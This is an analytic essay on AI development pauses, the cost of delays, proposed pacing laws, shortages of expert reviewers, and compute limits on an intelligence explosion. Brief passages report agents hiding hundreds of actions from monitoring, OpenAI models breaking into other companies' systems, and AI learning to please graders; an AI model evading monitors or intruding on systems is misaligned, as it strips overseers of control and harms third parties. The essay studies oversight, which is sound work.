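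Anthropic reported in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, though Amodei said no security incident had prompted this (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

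Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, and sometimes it comes late. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. However, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

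### How much progress does a pause cost?

The time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, according to METR's latest results. If that continues, the horizon grows by these amounts during delays of different lengths:

| Delay | Length | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 7% |
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 9% |
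| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, at its shortest | 6 weeks | 30% |
| A two-month delay | 2 months | 47% |
| A one-year delay | 1 year | 10-fold |

Suppose two companies each have a model with a 40-hour horizon, and one of them stops all work for six weeks. When it starts again, its rival has reached about 52 hours. If both then improve at the usual rate, the first company stays six weeks behind.

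The real pauses probably cause less delay than this, because none of them stopped all work. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, though far from all. Anthropic may also have more chips when it starts. If its computing power grows 2.5x a year, like the industry's, it will have 11% more computing power after six weeks.

Leaving chips idle isn't the main expense either. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If 100,000 chips had sat idle for two weeks, at an assumed $4 an hour each, the loss would have been about $134 million, less than OpenAI spends in a day. OpenAI could also have reduced that loss by using many of the chips for other work.

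OpenAI's new monitoring may delay it more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that checking its models' actions takes about 20% as much computing as the inference being checked. It therefore needs 20% more chips to do the same work with monitoring, and at the industry's growth rate of 2.5x a year, adding that many takes about ten weeks. The delay happens only once, because growth can then continue at the old rate. Monitoring also needs people, who have much less spare capacity than computers. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

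Investors didn't seem worried by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, though a broker's recommendation and the company's inclusion in a stock index that day may have helped. The article also cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a pause lasting beyond January could have effects in the second half of 2027.

### One company or all of them?

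A pause at one company affects who leads more than how fast AI advances. Suppose four companies take turns releasing the world's best model, with a new one every month. If one stops for six weeks, the other three continue, and users may wait a little longer for one new model. If all four stop, every later model arrives six weeks late.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the second case to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler pointed out in August that the AI companies had no such formal agreement. Anthropic's delay did not stop Google. On 18 November, when Anthropic's next model should have been in pretraining, Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plans. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because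 the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its models became too powerful to control. It dropped the pledge in February, partly because it argued that a developer who pauses alone lets others, who may be less careful, get ahead. Its present delay is much more limited. The company knows it will lose a few weeks, but it has not committed to waiting until the problem is solved.

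AI companies can't safely agree to stop together, because that might count as a cartel under competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei wants a law because it could remove the legal risk and also bind companies that would rather carry on.

His proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be partly exempt, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a new generation of models takes four months to develop, a 90-day wait makes each cycle 75% longer. If AI cuts development to two weeks, the same wait makes each cycle more than seven times as long. A company could then use a new generation to build the next at most about four times a year, however fast development became. Progress wouldn't stop completely during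 the wait, because the company could still use the older model to develop the next generation.

Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds but lack matching safety measures. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, but it would gradually weaken as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. Capability thresholds avoid that problem, but testers often can't measure a model's capabilities until the developer has finished much of the training. Amodei has not proposed any numbers.

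### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei (2026) started the discussion in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. He hopes to gain an extra year or two. In November he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks depend on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models. If he is right, extra time is worth having as long as developers use it for that work. Anthropic says it has already fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

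Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development, because authoritarian states might then get ahead. The same worry makes it hard to gain an extra year or two. If American companies are only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, they could lose their lead by slowing down that much on their own. Chinese progress might slow too, since catching up with a better model is easier than building the first one, but nobody can count on that. A delay of a year or more would probably require China's cooperation, which Amodei has also called for.

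Some critics think Amodei is doing too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards AI that improves itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that this makes its rivals race too. The criticism is partly fair. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors, but it is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

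Others object to slowing down at all. Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. Zuckerberg's approach relies on each company to stop in time. OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that companies will, because it made its biggest changes only after its models had broken into other companies' systems.

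Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown, and he would lose orders if companies trained fewer models. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that the laboratories would gain financially from a slower race, because each new model costs more and investors would see profits sooner. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that favor it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that they lose influence once voters care about an issue. These motives are a reason to examine the details of any law, such as which companies it exempts, but they don't show whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

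OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Human biology would then help set the limit for machines, but only because people chose to link the two. The gap would be hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. Language models also already predict text better than people do, so beating the human score is weak evidence that a model is more intelligent overall.

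### How quickly these limits can change

Chip factories take years to build, but a company can start a pause in a day, and OpenAI ended its September pause after 11 days. Anthropic calls its measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and it could extend or drop its delay in January. Governments usually act more slowly than companies, as Amodei complained in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But once a law is in place, it can stop a training run that has all the chips and power it needs, just as Texas has stopped approving new grid connections.

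Political support can change quickly too. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions. Another serious incident would strengthen those calls, but they would probably weaken if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

Developers can recover some of the time lost to a short pause, because chip factories keep working during it and developers can restart with more computing power. If a pause lasted long enough for investors to cancel data centres and chip orders, AI could remain short of computing power for years after it ended.

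## Is AI development short of engineers or of human attention?

Anthropic is moving engineers to safety and security. It can't copy them as it could copy a model, so the time they spend there must come from other work.

### A small number of researchers

Building a leading AI model takes fewer people than one might expect. DeepSeek listed about 200 authors on its 2025 paper about R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones of the time. Google listed more than 3,000 on its Gemini 2.5 report that year, but a list that long must include many people with small roles. The largest laboratories each employ thousands of people, many of whom sell products or run the business. Outsiders can't tell exactly how many do research, and "researcher" is a loose term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for anyone in the company's research organisation, including some who manage projects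 or build infrastructure.

The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, so AI labs have plenty of programmers to hire from, but they are short of people with experience of frontier models. Only a few companies have trained a model on 100,000 chips, and people mostly learn how on the job, so the shortage of chips also limits how many people can become experts.

Top researchers' pay shows how much companies want them. In 2025, Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Meta plans about $140 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, so a year of his pay would equal about four hours of that spending. If his decisions made the machines this buys 0.05% more useful, he would be worth the money. Pay at this level therefore reflects how many chips a researcher's decisions affect, as well as how rare good researchers are.

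Demand looks weaker for beginners than for experienced researchers. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* describes a constant line of young PhDs at OpenAI's booth at a conference. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told the reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and the article predicts that OpenAI will offer few human internships. That may suit the company today, but if laboratories stop training beginners, experienced researchers will be even scarcer in ten years, unless AI can replace them too.

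Immigration rules affect where researchers can work. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. The H-1B, the main American work visa for foreign graduates, is limited to 85,000 new visas a year for companies, and in September 2025 the government added a $100,000 charge for many new applicants. Meta could easily pay that for a top researcher, but a start-up might have to hire someone else. Strict rules probably hurt the United States more than they slow AI worldwide, since a researcher who can't move to California can often work in London or Beijing, though perhaps with fewer chips.

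### Chip technicians and electricians

Chip factories and data centres also need skilled manual workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install its equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The same year, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that American chip companies might fail to fill 67,000 of the 115,000 jobs they would add by 2030. The association lobbies for visas and training money, so the 67,000 figure may be too high.

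Immigration rules can restrict factory construction more than research. In September 2025, US immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery factory under construction in Georgia. Hyundai, one of the factory's owners, expected the raid to delay its opening by at least two or three months. A chip factory that relies on visiting specialists to install its machines runs the same risk.

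Electricians usually train for four or five years as apprentices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 80,000 openings for them a year over the next decade, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. AI companies can outbid almost anyone for these workers. Suppose a gigawatt data centre needs 2,000 electricians for two years and pays each an extra $100,000 a year, or $400 million in total. The 590,000 H100s that a gigawatt can run would cost about $18 billion, at roughly $30,000 each, so the extra pay would add a little over 2% to that cost. The electricians would come from other building projects, so people waiting for new homes would pay part of the cost, as phone buyers do with memory chips.

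A shortage of electricians can delay a particular site, but higher pay attracts apprentices, who qualify in about the time it takes to build and fill a chip factory. Training research experts takes far longer.

### Why twice the staff doesn't mean twice the progress

A laboratory that doubled its research staff would probably progress much less than twice as fast. Some of the new researchers would test ideas that colleagues were already testing, which Tadepalli calls "stepping on toes". If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, the laboratory would need four times the staff to go twice as fast.

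New researchers also need chips. If 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips for experiments, each has 100. Adding another 1,000 researchers cuts that to 50, so everyone runs smaller tests or waits longer for results.

Ideas get harder to find as well, because each can be discovered only once and people tend to find the easy ones first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

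Having more researchers can't always make up for having less talented ones, either. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Ten thousand students could label data faster than he could, but perhaps none of them would think of the experiment that matters. If so, a laboratory with plenty of staff can still be short of Radford's attention.

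### Amdahl's law

However much AI helps a researcher like Radford, the work he still has to do himself limits how much faster the whole job goes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and people now call it Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes ten hours, with eight spent writing and testing code and two spent deciding what to build and checking the result. Even if AI does the coding instantly, the job still takes two hours, so AI coding can make it at most five times faster.

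If AI does a share p of the job s times faster, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times faster:

| Share of the job that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10x faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 100x |

If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating 90% of a job instead of 80% doubles the speed of the whole job, and automating 95% doubles it again. The last few tasks that need a person therefore matter much more than the hours they used to take would suggest.

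AI can change how long the human part of the job takes, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. If AI code is harder to check and the two hours of human work become two and a half, the job can speed up at most fourfold instead of fivefold. If the company decides that one hour of checking and planning is enough, the limit rises to tenfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

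### Reviewers can't keep up

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a package of changes that a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and included when each developer started using AI. The researchers could therefore compare each person's output before and after, and use colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for other trends.

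The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. After accounting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to developers' own use of AI, most of which came gradually as they gained experience with it. Conditions were close to ideal, with no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may gain less. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

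The company had also hired more people, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the total number of pull requests with human comments rose about 1.7-fold, little more than the number of reviewers did, so careful review per person hardly changed even though twice as much work was arriving. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved the rest of the extra work without comment. This is good evidence that the company was short of human attention, because each reviewer gave little more of it despite the target and the unlimited AI budget.

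Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, in early 2024 and since. For developers who now run fleets of AI agents, the share fell from about half in early 2024, before such agents existed, to below 30%. Because people already reviewed less of these developers' work before the agents arrived, AI explains only part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI close without explicit review.

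Less review may do little harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so either much of the old review was unnecessary or the AI reviewers caught enough problems. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as a growing amount of code that nobody at the company understands.

### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from lines of code to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

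| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Anything below 1 means the inputs are complements. In a simple model with this elasticity and two equally important inputs, doubling AI output alone raises finished output by 21%, and an infinite amount raises it by only 26%.

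More releases don't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, in which case customers' attention limits the benefit of AI just as reviewers' attention does.

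The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, including much of the code inside an AI laboratory. Engineers there can use a new tool the day it works, without a release or an app store, so less may be lost between writing code and getting useful results.

### What the laboratories report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* points out, this is a share of code and not of people or their work. Estimates of how much faster Anthropic has become shrink as they cover more of the job:

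| What the estimate covers | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8x |
| Research staff's view of their own output with AI, March 2026 | About 4x |
| A researcher's total output, by an outside estimate | More than 2x |
| The pace of Anthropic's research as a whole, August 2026 | Less than 2x |

The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 research staff, according to gentic.news. It deserves some doubt, because METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made the outside estimate by starting from the figure for code and assuming that each line was as useful as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The last figure comes from Anthropic's own August risk report, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes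 it.

Amdahl's law can reconcile these numbers. If coding used to take 57% of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job goes twice as fast. The company's research could still speed up by less than that, because its researchers still share the same chips.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at list prices, which would come to about $150,000 over a working year. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how much of their time this took. One ten-minute correction in an eight-hour task takes only 2% of the time a person would need to do the task, but supervision takes far more if the person has to follow the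 agent's work closely to know when to step in.

AI has also freed some of the experts' time. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance has fallen because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding sessions.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, still under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error that Claude tends to make could affect both the research and the rating. Nobody outside the company has published a check.

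### Choosing which experiments to run

People in the field often say that choosing worthwhile experiments and judging the results are the skills that will stay human the longest. The ability to choose well, which researchers call taste, saves chips as well as time. If each experiment costs $1 million and one idea in ten works, each success costs $10 million. Someone whose ideas work one time in five halves that cost, which is as good as having twice as many chips for experiments. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion of its 2024 research compute on things other than final training runs, so even a small improvement in taste there could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

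In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have this skill. They took the main questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data has become too different from the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for chips to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

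The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reported their negative results honestly. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When their own AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, they added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

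This is a small study, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because they were specific, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the researchers gave it one of the questions. GPT-6 Astra came out later and might do better.

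Other evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic compared the next steps a model proposed during research sessions with those the human researchers took. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI likewise finds that high-level planning is a minimal part of what its agents write. In Anthropic's sessions, Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so for now AI seems to make experts more valuable.

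AI does best when the results of its experiments can be scored. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's results and the best possible ones, The Next Web reports, while two human researchers closed 23%. Kirgis and colleagues class this as a task that a computer can grade. With a clear score and enough chips, an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, so it needs less taste in choosing which to try. On an open-ended question, it has to decide for itself what counts as a good answer.

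### Judging work that is better than one's own

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Research results are rarely this easy to check. A reader has to decide whether the experiment tested the right thing, whether something else could explain the result, and whether the result matters.

These judgements get harder as the work gets better. A teacher can mark an essay by a student who writes better than she does, as long as she can follow the argument well enough to catch gaps and errors of fact. If she can't follow it, she can't tell a brilliant argument from one that is wrong but convincing. An AI system that has learned to please its graders makes this worse, because it becomes more convincing whether or not it is right.

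Written tests have a similar problem, because they can't distinguish between systems that get everything right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems now master, within months, tests whose designers expected them to last for years. Designing a harder test takes the time of people who know more than the model, and there are fewer of them each year.

AI can do some of the judging too. The Decoder reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had already got through the company's earlier checks, so this is a real gain, though the reviewer would still have missed most of them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all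 similar weight. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Mathematics shows how far automatic checking can go. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians no longer have to check those steps, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result matters. If that took 20 hours per manuscript, 500 manuscripts would take one expert five years of full-time work.

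Random checks can reduce the human attention needed to oversee an AI's work. An inspector who reads 1,000 randomly chosen pieces of work learns the average quality about equally well whether the AI produced 20,000 pieces or 20 million. But random checks can easily miss rare disasters. If 10 out of 10,000 changes are harmful and people check a random 5%, there is a 60% chance that they miss all ten, even if they would recognise any harmful change they saw. That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary app, but it may not be for an AI system that helps to build its successor, because one harmful change could carry over into every later model.

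Developers can also wait and see whether a new method works in practice. This needs the least expertise, because even someone who can't follow the reasoning can see that the next model is better. But it takes weeks or months of training and a lot of chips to make up for the missing judgement, and it misses flaws that appear only after the model is in use.

### How far can money loosen the shortage?

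A shortage of experts, which looks like a hiring problem to employers, is partly a biological one, because experts need decades of training and nobody can copy them. If companies could copy experts, one researcher like Alec Radford would be enough for the whole industry.

Higher pay mostly moves existing experts between laboratories. Anthropic spent roughly $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute, including staff, so doubling everyone's pay would have raised its total costs by at most 30%. With that raise, it could have hired many people away from its rivals. But if every laboratory had doubled its pay, most of the same people would have been doing the same work for more money.

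Over a few years, higher pay can also draw people from nearby fields. A physicist or financial analyst who already knows statistics and programming might become useful in a year or two, though their old field loses them. Attracting more students takes most of a decade, even if they are already at university. Children who start primary school now won't start work in AI until the late 2040s. By comparison, a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

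Companies can also pay people to work longer hours, but they can't pay anyone to read ten times as fast. Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 provides 50% more attention, at least until tiredness makes their decisions worse.

Delegating work to AI offers a larger gain than any hiring campaign could. If an expert needs two hours for a job that used to take ten, the company gets five times as much out of the same person. But the gain comes only from tasks that AI can do, so the expert's day fills up with the ones it can't, and each hour of the expert's judgement becomes more valuable. Genewein and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to increase the pressure to automate whatever people still do. Meta's offer of $250 million over four years gives a sense of that pressure. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, one hour of that researcher's time costs about $31,000.

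## If AI takes over AI research, which constraint binds next?

If AI systems could do nearly everything that AI researchers do, a laboratory could run thousands of them on its chips. They would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those would find still better algorithms. If AI progress then kept accelerating without more chips or human researchers, it would be a software intelligence explosion. The shortage of human experts would matter much less, but the AI researchers would still need chips, both to run on and for their experiments.

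### Can thinking replace experiments?

Good researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- R is research effort, which determines how fast algorithms improve.
- K is research compute, the computation available for experiments.
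- L is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and labour has the remaining weight.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take equal weights, start with K and L both at 1, and multiply labour by ten without adding compute. If σ is 0.5, both kinds of exponent equal −1, so R is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8. Other values of σ give these results:

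| σ | Research effort with 10x the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1x (no gain) | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.67 | 2.3x | 4x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 3.0x | 1,024x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5x | No limit |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference to the effect of a tenfold increase in labour, but it matters enormously for an explosion, because any value below 1 caps the speed of research.

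A company can raise that ceiling by shifting chips from AI researchers to experiments. Suppose it starts with half its chips on each, and better software makes the AI researchers ten times as efficient. With σ at 0.5, the best split is 24% of the chips for AI researchers and 76% for experiments. Research then goes 2.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if the company moves no chips. With unlimited efficiency, nearly all the chips could run experiments, and the ceiling would be fourfold instead of twofold.

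### Ideas get harder to find

Faster research this year doesn't guarantee even faster research next year, because each discovery tends to take more work than the last. Bloom and colleagues, for example, found that the number of researchers needed to double chip density had risen 18-fold.

An explosion can still happen if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms. If efficiency exactly doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who provide the next doubling of effort, and progress continues at a steady rate. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort is called the return to research. Progress speeds up if the return is 1.2, for example, and slows down if it is only 0.8.

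Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so the return by this measure was nearly five. Increasingly expensive factories contributed some of that progress, so the return to research alone was lower. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while the return stays well above one.

The evidence is less encouraging for software. Tadepalli compares published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates have ranges that include one, so they don't show whether software research yields enough improvement to sustain its own progress.

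### What AI companies' spending suggests about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, with its staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental price.

The price of compute fell sharply compared with wages over those years. A company that can easily replace people with compute should then buy much more compute per employee. In the formula, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and ten times the labour would speed up research about 4.6 times.

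Another version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. Each FLOP became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily substitute researchers for experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

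These two answers lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate of θ × A^φ × R^λ. Here θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, further proportional gains get harder as algorithms improve. Once AI can do all the researchers' work, an explosion requires:

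- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1;
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1;
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1.

If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, for instance, their sum is 1.1, so there is an explosion when σ is above 1. When σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the sum falls to 0.8, so there is no explosion. When σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

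The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so the experiments version depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They warn that this version could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio.

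The compute version isn't robust either. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers σ to 1.49 (standard error 0.67). Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which would bring back a ceiling, though with equal weights it would be about 300 times the present pace.

Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* also supports the idea that size matters. It reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab which finds that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. That fits the large gains from Transformers in big training runs. If it holds for future discoveries, a laboratory with a million AI researchers could have plenty of promising ideas but too little compute to find out which ones work.

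### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Tom Davidson had answered an earlier form of the objection four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle very advanced AI. Epoch AI had raised the objection, citing an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that with a value like that, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers worked on it.

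Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity of substitution (σ) in AI research. Factory studies typically compare labour-to-capital ratios that differ by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by a factor of many thousands. Companies also substitute more easily when they have time to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days. In addition, factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

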